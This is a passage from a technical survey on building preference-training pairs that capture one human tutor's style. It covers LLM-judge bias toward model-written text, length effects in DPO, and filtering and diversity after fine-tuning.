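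Scarlatos and colleagues found that human utterances often did better than GPT-4o's at drawing out correct answers because they were concise. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on average, but labels based only on the student's answer would have favoured the human utterance in many pairs. How often the human utterance wins depends on the weight $\lambda$. At the average teaching scores in the table, it beats GPT-4o's only if its predicted chance of drawing out a correct answer is about 44 percentage points higher. With $\lambda$ at 0.75 the required lead is about 21 points, and with $\lambda$ at 1 it is 10.

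The researchers also retrained the model with different weights on the student's answer. Higher weights generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the teaching score. But raising the weight from 0.75 to 1 did not improve correctness further, and ignoring the student's answer gave a lower teaching score than a weight of 0.25. They suggest a weight between 0.5 and 0.75.

LLMKT and GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and graded the trained model, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write replies that those two models score highly. The trained model mostly gained by setting smaller, more concrete tasks, which students are more likely to get right whether or not they learn more. It was not tested with real students. Two university students compared the replies for 50 turns without knowing their source, and they also put the trained model first, giving it 8.55 for teaching,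 against 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors. But they barely agreed with each other. Their teaching scores had a correlation of 0.15, and their rankings of how likely each reply was to draw out a correct answer had a rank correlation of 0.06.

### Labels from listeners and outcomes

Scarlatos and colleagues needed a simulated student because the recorded student had responded only to what the tutor actually said. Any label based on a listener's reaction has this problem, because the recording contains no reaction to the alternative reply.

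In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired ChatGPT replies that users complained about with preferred replies written by GPT-4. They searched about 148,000 conversations for messages in which users expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as "revise it". GPT-4 identified the complaints and agreed moderately with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a reply to match, which gave 20,281 pairs. The complaint is evidence against the dispreferred reply, but the user never saw the preferred one. In tutoring, this method would count a student's confused "what?" against the tutor's utterance, whereas labelling by source would always mark that utterance as preferred.

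A listener can also choose between several replies in the same turn. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) used a building task in which three Directors each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a Builder what to do. Models play every role. The Builder receives three instructions, makes one move and confirms it in words. If the confirmation names a single Director, that Director's instruction is the preferred reply. Otherwise, it is the instruction that shares the most colour, size and position words with the confirmation. The other two instructions are dispreferred. Two hundred games produced 6,201 pairs.

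The Builder had a tool that estimated how much each instruction would advance the structure, so it chose instructions for their likely effect as well as their clarity. But it could make only one move per turn, so it would still pass over a good instruction about another part of the structure.

In the games, SFT on the preferred instructions often made the Directors slightly worse, and VanderHoeven and colleagues call the gains from DPO "fragile". They also checked whether instructions gave the right colour, size and layer, and the result depended on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, which had also written the training instructions, a Qwen model's score rose from 0.846 after SFT to 0.880 after DPO. With GPT-5.4-mini as judge, it fell from 0.768 to 0.751.

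Another option is to simulate what happens after each reply. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, had a coach model and a client model talk until a chosen turn. The coach then writes three alternative replies, the client answers each in three ways, and both steps happen once more, so the tree has 81 endings. An LLM judge scores every coach utterance from 1 to 5 on three dimensions: encouraging the client's own reasons to change, responding well to reasons against changing, and empathy. The scores of later turns then count towards earlier ones:

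$$Q_d(n) = r_d(n) + \gamma \cdot \text{the average of } Q_d \text{ over the replies that follow } n.$$

Here $r_d(n)$ is the judge's score for utterance $n$ on dimension $d$, and is zero for the client's utterances. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later turns. An open question whose own score is middling can rank above the alternative if it gets the client talking about change.

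One coach reply is preferred to another at the same level of the tree only if its $Q$ is at least as high on all three dimensions and higher on at least one. A reply with values of 8, 7 and 9 is therefore preferred to one with 8, 6 and 9, but forms no pair with one that has 9, 6 and 9. This rule avoids having to decide how much empathy counts relative to the other dimensions, the kind of decision Scarlatos and colleagues have to make when they set the weight $\lambda$.

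The trained coach averaged 4.24 on the judge's scale across four simulated clients, compared with 2.77 after SFT alone and 3.99 for GPT-5.5 with the full scoring rubric in its prompt. A trained practitioner who didn't know the judge's choices agreed with 62 out of 80 of them. Long and colleagues had picked pairs with large score differences for this check, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be lower. Agreement fell from 18 out of 20 early in training to 13 out of 20 at the ninth round, then rose to 15 at the twelfth. The researchers attribute the fall to the coach's alternatives becoming closer in quality, which left fewer obvious mistakes to agree on.

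### Automatic scores without a listener's verdict

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, also started from users' conversations, but used a judge to find the bad replies. The users were talking to Moshi, a speech model that can listen and speak at the same time. Mistral Large 2, a text model, rated Moshi's replies from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether they interrupted the user. A low-rated reply became the dispreferred one in a pair. If its content was at fault, Mistral wrote a better reply. If Moshi had only spoken too soon, the preferred reply could be the same words at the right moment, so the pair differed only in timing.

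This produced more than 150,000 pairs. Training improved question answering by an average of 3.1% on three benchmarks and safety by an average of 6.9% on two.

PersoDPO replaces the judge's overall verdict with a set of metrics. Afzoon and colleagues had six language models reply to the same prompts, then scored each reply by averaging four automatic measures of coherence and fit with the speaker's persona and adding a bonus for keeping to the requested length and format. They kept only pairs with a large enough difference in score, about 9,000. PersoDPO beat ordinary DPO on three of the four measures, including 0.44 against 0.29 on one measure of persona fit, but scored 0.70 against 0.98 on a measure of coherence. The comparison is biased towards PersoDPO because the same four measures had helped to choose its training pairs, while the pairs for ordinary DPO only contrasted correctly formatted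 replies with incorrectly formatted ones.

### LLM judges and model-written text

Apart from the tutoring pairs, all of these datasets compare one model's reply with another's. A judge's preference for model-written text matters much more when a person wrote one of the replies.

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 of these choices. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

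Using a judge that wrote neither reply, the obvious precaution, wouldn't have helped much here. Żatuchin found that models favoured each other's writing about as much as their own. They chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted, a difference that could be due to chance.

With newer models and medical questions, judges did favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. A possible reason for the difference is that a model's medical answer reflects what the model already treats as true, so it may agree with that answer when judging. Żatuchin makes this point about an earlier experiment on question answering. Two product descriptions based on the same facts give a judge less to agree or disagree with.

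Length can't fully explain the shared preference. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, compared human and model-written summaries of about 100 words each, using nine model judges with at most about 12 billion parameters. The human summary rarely won in more than 94,000 judgements. For nearly all the judges, the preference for the model's summary was strongest when it shared few words and phrases with the human one. If the same holds for dialogue, a judge will be less biased towards replies from a model fine-tuned on the tutors' own conversations than towards replies from a general model.

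Formatting accounts for some of the bias. A tutor typing in a chat window seldom uses headings, bullets or bold type. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four out of five LLM judges chose replies with this formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human rate, 57%, came from only two annotators and 30 pairs, though the gaps are large.

Some simple algebra explains why the bias is worse in human-versus-model pairs. Suppose a judge's score is a reply's quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ if a model wrote it. For two model-written replies, the difference in score is

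$$(q_1 + b) - (q_2 + b) = q_1 - q_2,$$

and the bonus cancels, much as the term that depends only on the context cancels in DPO. For a human reply and a model reply, the difference is $q_{\text{human}} - q_{\text{model}} - b$, so the human reply wins only if it is better by more than $b$. The bonus also pushes in the same direction in every such pair. DPO can therefore learn it as a preference for model-like prose, which defeats much of the purpose of collecting human utterances.

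Scarlatos and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much this bias could matter. GPT-4o rated its own utterances 2.4 points above the human tutors', while the two annotators put the gap at 0.7. The figures come from different samples, and the researchers had removed low-quality human utterances before the annotators began, so bias may explain only part of the difference. If bias explained all of the difference, it would add about 0.09 to the combined score of each GPT-4o utterance, nearly the 0.1 needed to form a pair.

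### Swapping the order and checking against people

Many judges also favour whichever reply comes first or last. In the runs where Żatuchin could measure this, position decided a median of 40% of items and a maximum of 84%. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the replies, and to discard the pair or call it a tie if the judge picks a different reply the second time.

Showing each pair in both orders and dropping the choices that change removes only the effect of position. It can make a preference for model-written text easier to see, because position-driven choices pull the totals towards 50%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but in 83% once Żatuchin excluded the items that position had decided. Fang and colleagues accepted a choice only if it was the same in both orders, and the human summaries still rarely won.

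Developers should also hide who wrote each response from the judge. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges gave the same text higher scores under a human name than under a model's. When names are visible, judges can favour the human's response for its name and the model's for its prose, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to balance. Hiding the names does not remove the bias towards the model's prose.

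To measure what remains, people have to judge a sample of the same pairs, in random order and without knowing who wrote each reply. Agreement with their judgements should also be calculated separately for the pairs in which they preferred the human reply, since a developer collecting human utterances most needs to get those right. If people prefer the model's reply in 70 pairs out of 100, a judge that always chooses the model's reply agrees with them 70% of the time but is wrong about all 30 of the other pairs.

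A judge that passed such a check on older data may fail on new replies. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed well with people in an earlier study of stories. On stories from newer models, it preferred the reasoning model's version in 59 out of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. Models wrote both stories in each pair, so a judge can have a strong preference that readers don't share even when neither text has a human author.

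Once a developer has measured the judge's bias toward model replies, they can require a larger lead before a model's reply beats a human one. This corrects the overall rate at which human replies win, but it may not correct the particular pairs that were mislabelled. Alternatively, people can label all the human-versus-model pairs and the judge can label the rest.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Shi and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on 63% of reply comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 57%. With 80 pairs, Long and colleagues could estimate the agreement rate only to within about nine percentage points either way. A developer who wants that precision separately for pairs where the human response won and pairs where the model response won needs 80 of each.

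## Filtering pairs and controlling unintended differences

Lee and colleagues paired human replies with model replies. Ideally, the two replies in a pair would differ only in the tutor's own style, but two pairs in the paper's appendix differ in much more than that.

### Two pairs from the tutoring data

In one pair, a student needs the area of a shape made of a rectangle and a triangle, and has just found the area of the rectangle. The model replies "Great!" The tutor starts with "Fab", points out that the triangle's sides aren't labelled, gives the widths of the whole shape and the rectangle, and asks how wide the triangle is.

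The choice between "Fab" and "Great" is a matter of personal style, but most of the other differences between the two responses are not. The tutor wrote 34 words and moved on to the triangle, while the model wrote one word and left the student with nothing to do. Almost any tutor would have moved on to the triangle eventually, so training on this pair mainly teaches a model to finish its turn.

The other pair comes from a conversation about ½ × 3. The student has reached 1½ with the tutor's help but then picks 1/6 from the answer options. The tutor says no, compares sharing something among six people with sharing it between two, and sends the student back to the options with D ruled out. The model writes "A is 3/2" and adds two emojis. The tutor's reply is 53 words long and leaves the choice to the student, while the model's is three words long and gives the answer away. The pair is also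 misleading about style, because the tutor had used emojis earlier in the conversation but only the model's reply, the dispreferred one, contains any. The pair therefore trains the model away from one of the tutor's habits.

Both pairs would be useful to a developer who wanted a better tutor, but they are weak evidence of how these tutors differ from other tutors. Two examples can't show how common such large differences are in the rest of the data, though.

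### Why long replies count for more

DPO gives length extra influence because it sums log-probabilities over the whole reply. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 40-token reply gains 2.0 and a 2-token reply gains 0.1. With beta at 1, the value Lee and colleagues used, a margin of 2.0 reduces the loss on a pair from 0.693 to 0.127, while a margin of 0.1 reduces it only to 0.644. For the short reply to gain 2.0, each of its tokens would have to become 2.7 times as probable, compared with about 5% more probable for each token in the long reply.

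Training can easily produce that 5%, whatever the tutor wrote, by making the model less likely to stop. At every position, the model assigns some probability to the marker that ends the reply. If that probability averaged 5% and training cut it to almost nothing, the other tokens would share the freed probability, and each token of the long reply would become about 5% more likely.

Lee and colleagues got longer replies when they applied their steering vector at full strength, which they attribute to the summed log-probabilities in the loss. They left the loss unchanged and applied the vector at lower strength, choosing half strength for their example replies. This reduces the tendency to keep writing, but it also weakens any effect the vector has on style.

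Another remedy is to divide each reply's change in log-probability by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\text{margin} = \beta\left(\frac{\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

Averaging over tokens makes a gain of 0.05 per token count the same in a reply of any length. Beta has to be larger, because the averages are much smaller than the sums. SimPO, a method related to DPO, also averages over tokens, but it uses the log-probabilities directly, so it needs no reference model.

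Averaging makes single tokens very influential in short replies. Raising one token's log-probability by 1 raises the average by 0.5 in a 2-token reply and by 0.025 in a 40-token reply. Averaging also removes only the extra weight of long replies, so if the preferred reply is longer in most pairs, the model can still learn to write more. A developer can reduce the length difference by sampling several model replies for each turn and keeping the one closest in length to the tutor's.

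### Differences in what a reply does

Replies of equal length can still differ in their dialogue acts, meaning what a speaker does with a turn, such as asking, informing or thanking. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to label the dialogue acts in conversations with at least four user turns, taken from existing preference datasets. GPT-4o also compared the two replies in each pair on twelve conversational maxims. Most of these derive from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful, informative, relevant and clear. The others, such as being open about one's limits, concern AI systems in particular.

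| Dataset | Replies differ in dialogue act | Preferred reply satisfies more maxims | Dispreferred reply satisfies more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, test set | 77% | 75% | 20% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, training set | 77% | 75% | 19% |
| Nectar | 59% | 81% | 6% |
| WildFeedback | 36% | 82% | 9% |

The figures for dialogue acts are probably somewhat high. Ramnath and colleagues combine all the acts in a turn into one label, so "Okay, thanks!" is positive feedback plus thanking, and a reply that gives the same answer but adds a thank-you counts as different. When they checked a sample by hand, 84% of the dialogue-act labels and 96% of the maxim labels were correct. WildFeedback's lower figure makes sense because GPT-4 wrote its preferred replies to the same requests that ChatGPT had answered badly.

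Models wrote both replies in these datasets, so the rates may not apply to pairs in which a human wrote one reply. Both tutoring pairs would count as different. In the first, "Great!" only gives feedback, while the tutor gives feedback and asks a question. In the second, "A is 3/2" only gives information, while the tutor rejects an answer, explains why and tells the student what to do next.

Keeping only pairs in which both responses perform the same dialogue act would leave wording as the main difference. It would also discard the turns in which this tutor asks a question where others would explain, and those turns are the most informative for a tutor who teaches by questioning.

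### PIVOT's seven tutor moves

*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) targets the choice of act by training a set of steering vectors for each of seven tutor moves, using pairs in which the same model wrote both replies. The examples below continue the conversation about 3n + 4 = 19, in which the student has guessed 5.

| Move | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Judges the answer and stops | "That's right." |
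| Pump | Invites the student to say more | "Go on." |
| Focusing | Asks about the student's own reasoning | "How did you get 5?" |
| Hint | Adds a clue but leaves real work to do | "Remember that 3n means 3 times n." |
| Prompt | Leaves a very short gap to fill | "So 3 × 5 + 4 is…?" |
| Assertion | States the answer or explanation | "3 × 5 + 4 is 19, so 5 is right." |
| Metacognition | Asks how the learning feels | "How confident are you with equations?" |

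A hint has no natural opposite to serve as the dispreferred reply. Fawzi and colleagues use the model's own errors instead, meaning the other moves it produces when it should be giving a hint. For each target move, training repeats these steps:

1. The model, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and frozen weights, continues a tutoring conversation with the current vectors added. Its prompt asks for tutoring in general, for the target move, or for a move that has been scarce so far.
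2. An LLM judge names the move in each reply. Two further judges check that the reply is relevant to the conversation and that it is fluent, which filters out poor replies.
3. Replies that make the target move become preferred, and replies that make another move become dispreferred.
4. Each pair receives a weight.
5. A weighted DPO loss, with beta at 0.1, updates the vectors at twelve layers together. A penalty on their size keeps the vectors from growing too large.

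The weight of a pair is

$$w = \max(1 - \delta,\ \epsilon)\; w_c,$$

where $\delta$ is a penalty for a preferred reply that is malformed or too long, $\epsilon$ is a floor, and $w_c$ grows with how often the model produces move $c$ in place of the target. If the model keeps stating answers when it should hint, pairs that prefer a hint to an assertion count for more. Compared with equal weights, this raised the share of replies with the right move slightly for most moves and considerably for metacognition.

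The filtering depends on the judge labelling the moves correctly. Two people labelled 160 replies, and Cohen's kappa was 0.93 between the two people and 0.95 between them and the judge. Agreement was complete for relevance and fluency. The paper's main text reports agreement between the two people above 0.88 for every move, but its appendix gives 0.846 for focusing. The researchers also used the disagreements to refine the judges' instructions, so agreement on new replies may be lower.

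At a steering strength of 1.5, the judge found the intended move in 88.9% of replies on MathDial, 88.2% on ConvoLearn, a set of earth science dialogues, and 80.6% on StudyChat, which comes from a university AI course and was not used in training. About 96% of the ConvoLearn replies were relevant, but only 75% of those on the other two datasets were. Above a strength of 2, both relevance and fluency fell sharply. As in Scarlatos and colleagues' study, the judges that graded the replies had also labelled the training pairs, which may inflate the scores.

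Feedback was hard to isolate. At a strength of 1, only 48% of the replies meant as feedback contained only feedback. Subtracting a little of the vectors for hint, assertion, focusing and pump raised this to 73%, but increasing the strength to 1.5 instead gave 72%.

Thirty teachers then used the vectors as sliders to steer short maths conversations with a simulated student. Twenty-two preferred the conversation they had steered to an unsteered one generated from the same prompt, three preferred the unsteered one and five had no preference. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 4.23 for whether replies were supportive without revealing too much and 3.77 for how clear the effects of the controls were. But the comparison favoured the steered conversation, because the teachers knew it was theirs and could adjust the sliders and regenerate until they were satisfied. The result is good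 evidence that teachers like having the controls but weaker evidence that the replies are better. The study did not measure students' learning.

Because no human replies went into the pairs, the vectors contain nothing about how any particular tutor gives a hint.

### Removing only the style cue

Wording can also be the target, if the two replies are otherwise alike. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. The prompt named the character and listed the character's typical words and punctuation. To make a dispreferred reply, Zhu deleted this list from the prompt and ran the SFT model again on the same sentence. The result kept the meaning but sounded bland. Zhu then dropped any pair whose length ratio fell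 outside 0.6 to 1.5, a rule that would remove both tutoring pairs above.

The model also writes a short plan before each sentence, explaining how the character would put it, and the plans turned out to offer a shortcut. If the two sides of a pair have different plans, DPO can widen the margin by changing the probabilities of the plans and leave the sentences much as they were. Zhu therefore gives both sides the preferred side's plan. For a plan $p$ followed by a sentence $s$,

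$$\log \pi(p, s \mid x) = \log \pi(p \mid x) + \log \pi(s \mid x, p).$$

The term for the plan is the same on both sides and cancels from the margin, so only the sentences can separate them.

With separate plans, the model reached 100% accuracy on the pairs by step 60 of training, but its style score stayed at 0.610, no better than after SFT. With shared plans, its accuracy varied between 82% and 95%, and the style score rose to 0.632. The score counts resemblance to the character only when the sentence keeps its meaning. The gain is small and comes from 150 test sentences, so the difference in training accuracy is stronger evidence for the shortcut. An LLM judge rated the DPO model closer to the characters than its SFT version, 3.14 against 2.79 out of 5, but gave 3.80 to a simpler SFT model that wrote no plans.

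Tightly controlled pairs share many tokens, so as the dispreferred sentences became less probable, the preferred ones did too. Zhu stopped training at step 150 as a compromise.

The method also needs a list of cues to delete. For a tutor, a developer could find cues such as "Fab" and frequent emojis by counting words and symbols, but a habit of waiting one more turn before giving the answer would be much harder to list.

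### Do larger score gaps help?

A common filter keeps only pairs whose replies receive clearly different scores. Scarlatos and colleagues, for example, required a difference of at least 0.1. This removes doubtful labels, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily make a better pair.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested the effect of widening the quality gap between preferred and dispreferred replies. It kept the preferred replies fixed and replaced the dispreferred ones with replies that a reward model scored lower. The trained models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare replies and corrects for their length. Widening the average gap in reward score from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the benchmark score from 31.6 to 33.0. In another dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the preferred replies while keeping the gap about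 the same added 7 to 9 points.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps. They measured the gap as the DPO margin, computed with a preference-trained model and the SFT model it came from. A small margin means that the trained model hardly separates the two replies, so the pair should still have a strong effect on the weights. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on all of them on seven of eight AlpacaEval scores, though some differences were tiny, such as 17.92 against 17.84 on a dataset of human preferences. The largest gain in length-corrected score was on the Skywork dataset, from 18.13 with all pairs to 20.56, but a random 10% of Skywork scored 19.60, so part of that gain came from using less data.

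These findings are more compatible than they seem, because "gap" means a difference in quality in one and a difference in learned preference in the other. Making a bad reply worse adds little, and so does including a pair that a trained model already separates easily. But the smallest gaps in Qi and colleagues' ranking include negative ones, where the trained model ranks the dispreferred reply higher. Such a pair may be a hard case or mislabelled, and a developer can't tell which from the gap.

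The right cut-off also depends on the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to pairs above a threshold. Setting the threshold too high on data with small gaps made a Llama model repeat itself, and setting it too low on data with large gaps weakened a Mistral model.

None of these experiments measured how closely a model resembled one person. A filter that favours large quality gaps looks like a poor choice for achieving that resemblance, since it would easily pass a pair that sets "Great!" against a full teaching turn. If the model had written "Great. How wide is the triangle?" and the tutor "Fab. How wide is the triangle?", the two would be almost equal in quality, so the filter would disfavour the pair even though it isolates one of the tutor's habits.

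### What filters remove from an unusual speaker

A filter for near-duplicates would probably discard the "Fab" pair as well. Ramnath and colleagues found a notable number of pairs whose replies meant the same or were equally plausible, and they recommend removing such pairs or letting annotators call a tie. But when the goal is to imitate a speaker, two replies with the same meaning can still differ in wording that the model should learn. It is therefore safer to compare words than meanings, and to drop only pairs that are identical apart from spacing.

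Each of the other filters also has a kind of speaker that it treats badly.

| Filter | What it should remove | What it may remove from an unusual speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score gap in the human reply's favour | Doubtful labels | Blunt or very short turns that the judge marks down |
| Only the smallest margins | Pairs that are already easy to separate | The turns least like anyone else's |
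| Near-duplicates | Pairs with nothing to learn from | Favourite words in otherwise ordinary replies |
| Relevance and fluency | Mistakes and garbled text | Fragments, private jokes, unusual spelling and punctuation |
| Similar length | Length as a shortcut | Most turns by a terse or long-winded speaker |
| Same dialogue act | Differences in what the reply does | Questions where other speakers would explain |

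PIVOT's fluency judge is instructed to mark down missing words, excessive punctuation and unfinished output. These criteria suit a model under strong steering, where such flaws usually mean that something has broken, but they could lead the judge to reject an entirely typical turn from a human tutor. In Lee and colleagues' data, for example, a student said that a pattern of dots goes up in fours, and the tutor replied with only "6, 10, 14," to start the sequence for the student to think about.

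Filtering by length can also make the remaining pairs unrepresentative. Suppose a tutor's turns are usually half as long as the model's. Zhu's length rule would remove most of that tutor's pairs and keep those where the tutor wrote unusually much or the model unusually little. A model trained on them would learn from the tutor's least typical turns. Lee and colleagues' tutors had an average of 74 training dialogues each, with a standard deviation of 75, so some had few to begin with. Counting the remaining pairs for each speaker, and comparing the speaker's average turn length and share of questions before and after filtering, is an easy way to detect the problem.

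A quality filter can also check for only one kind of error. For example, a developer can check a tutor's arithmetic without asking a judge to rate the teaching or the English, because a wrong sum is an error whoever writes it. The earlier turn that gave 3 × 5 + 4 as 18 would fail this check, and "6, 10, 14," would pass.

For the remaining differences, replacing the model's reply is usually better than discarding the tutor's turn, because the developer can sample as many model replies as needed but has only one version of the tutor's turn. In the triangle example, the developer could sample until the model also asked for the triangle's width in a sentence or two. But a reply chosen because it resembles the tutor's is no longer a random draw from the fine-tuned model. If tutors in general often stop at "Great!", replacing that reply also removes a real difference between them and this tutor.

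## What it means for a fine-tuned model to represent the average speaker

A preference pair that contrasts one tutor with tutors in general needs a reply to represent the general group, and the original chat doesn't contain one. Lee and colleagues generate this reply with a pooled model, fine-tuned on the dialogues of all 21 tutors together. Whether that model represents the average tutor depends on which average is meant and on what fine-tuning does to a model in practice.

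### Mixture, most common reply and midpoint

Suppose 12 of the 21 tutors explain each step in a few sentences, while the other 9 type a few words. All 21 have taught equally often, and nothing in the dialogue context shows who is teaching.

The average can mean the mixture of all speakers, with both styles in their true proportions. A perfectly fitted model gives expansive replies a total probability of 12/21. At temperature 1, where the model draws each token with the probability it assigns to that token, 57% of its replies are expansive and 43% are terse.

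The average can also mean the most common reply. If a developer always chooses the more likely style, every reply is expansive and none reflects the style of the nine terse tutors.

"The average speaker" can also mean a midpoint between the 21 tutors, a reply of medium length that none of them would write. Neither procedure produces such a reply, though an imperfect model might do so by accident if it opens like one tutor and continues like another.

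The choice matters for preference pairs. In the table, a terse reply counts as 0 and an expansive one as 1. Each difference is the tutor's value minus the stand-in's, averaged over many pairs.

| Stand-in | Difference for an expansive tutor | Difference for a terse tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| Most common reply | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The differences cancel across the 21 tutors only with the mixture, as they should for an average. Single pairs are still noisy, since 57% of an expansive tutor's pairs compare two expansive replies. If the most common reply is used instead, expansive tutors seem to have no style of their own on this point.

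Sampling settings can move a model from the mixture towards the most common reply. At temperature 0.6, the expansive share rises from 57% to 62% if a single token determines the style. Lee and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but with top-p at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. If 20 of 21 equally active tutors always opened with "Great" and the other always opened with "Fab", "Great" would have a probability of 95.2%, so the model would never write "Fab".

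### Does fine-tuning reduce diversity?

Lee and colleagues justify the pooled model by saying that SFT makes replies less diverse and so draws the model towards a generic average tutor. That sounds more like a tutor who gives the most common kind of reply than like the mixture of replies. Their claim also doesn't follow from the SFT loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues pointed out that this loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution in the data, and a model that did so would still give terse replies 43% of the time.

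The argument that fine-tuning reduces diversity therefore depends on data being limited. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) accept in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, which Lee and colleagues cite, that SFT matches the data distribution when data is plentiful. But fine-tuning sets are small and usually show one reply per context. For example, four possible next tokens might have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the third being the one recorded in the data. One training step then changes the tokens' scores, from which the model computes probabilities, in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The step lowers the score of every alternative, however sensible, so training on "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely. Repeating the step on the same example would keep pushing the recorded token's probability towards 1.

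Their alternative loss, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), changes which tokens pay. For one token position it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x)\right] - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad q(v) \propto \pi_\theta(v \mid x)^{1/\tau},$$

where $y$ is the recorded token, $x$ is everything before it, and $q$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution, which training treats as fixed at each step. With $\tau$ at 1 the training steps are those of SFT. Li and colleagues mostly used 0.7, which changes the four scores in proportion to −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. Likely alternatives lose a little more than under SFT and unlikely ones lose less, so more of what the model knew before fine-tuning survives.

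Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 61,000 examples for three epochs. On held-out examples, next-token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, averaged 0.42 after SFT and 0.76 after GEM. They also drew 32 answers to each of 100 questions and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower values mean more variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) reports a broader test on six models, with short instructions and story openings as prompts. The table gives both papers' results for Llama 3.1 8B.

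| Self-BLEU | Before SFT | After SFT | After GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, chat questions | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.6 |
| Klypa and Cherednichenko, short instructions | 12.2 | 44.5 | 25.9 |

The reduction from SFT was small, at 2.5 points, though Li and colleagues describe it as significant. They had given the original model five worked examples in its prompt, which had probably already narrowed its answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko found a much larger loss, and the change went in the same direction in every case except a Qwen model writing stories. Some of what disappeared was bad text, since an LLM judge's quality score for the Llama model rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5.

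Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity to forgetting and to the neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. The neglect of rare patterns is the greater worry for a pooled model, because one tutor's habit of saying "Fab" is a rare pattern. When they used a loss function that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, Self-BLEU for Llama fell from 44.5 to 28.3. Combining this with GEM lowered it to 20.9.

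Neither experiment shows that SFT produces an average speaker. Both compare a fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, but showing this would require a comparison with the people in the data. Their main fine-tuning sets consisted of model-written answers, which may be less varied than human conversation, so some of the lost diversity could accurately reflect the data. A model can also become less diverse by settling on habits that few of the speakers have.

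GEM doesn't reproduce the mixture either, because its optimum is the data distribution raised to the power $\tau$ and rescaled, which makes rare replies too common. With $\tau$ at 0.7, the expansive share would be 55% instead of 57%, and the one tutor's "Fab" would appear 11% of the time instead of 5%. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to SFT on a temperature-scaled version of the model, so sampling at temperature 0.7 would in theory restore the right proportions.

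Overfitting also affects preference pairs, because each tutoring context has only one recorded reply, from one tutor. A model that memorises this reply moves towards that tutor's words in that context rather than towards the average. A developer should therefore sample the dispreferred replies in dialogues that the pooled model did not see during SFT.

### What earlier turns reveal about the speaker

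The 57% figure assumed that the context doesn't show who is teaching. In real dialogues it usually does, at least in part, because the tutor's earlier turns are in it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the distribution of human replies as

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz,$$

where $z$ stands for the speaker, including the speaker's mood, beliefs and goals. With 21 tutors and nothing else to distinguish, the integral becomes a sum of 21 terms, each weighted by how likely that tutor is given the context. Kang and colleagues use the word "binding" for the way in which earlier dialogue narrows these weights to speakers who fit it.

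Binding can happen fast. If expansive tutors write a long turn 80% of the time and terse tutors 20% of the time, independently from turn to turn, each short turn quadruples the odds that the tutor is terse.

| Earlier turns, all short | Chance that the tutor is terse | Chance that the next turn is long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 54% |
| 1 | 75% | 35% |
| 2 | 92% | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 21% |

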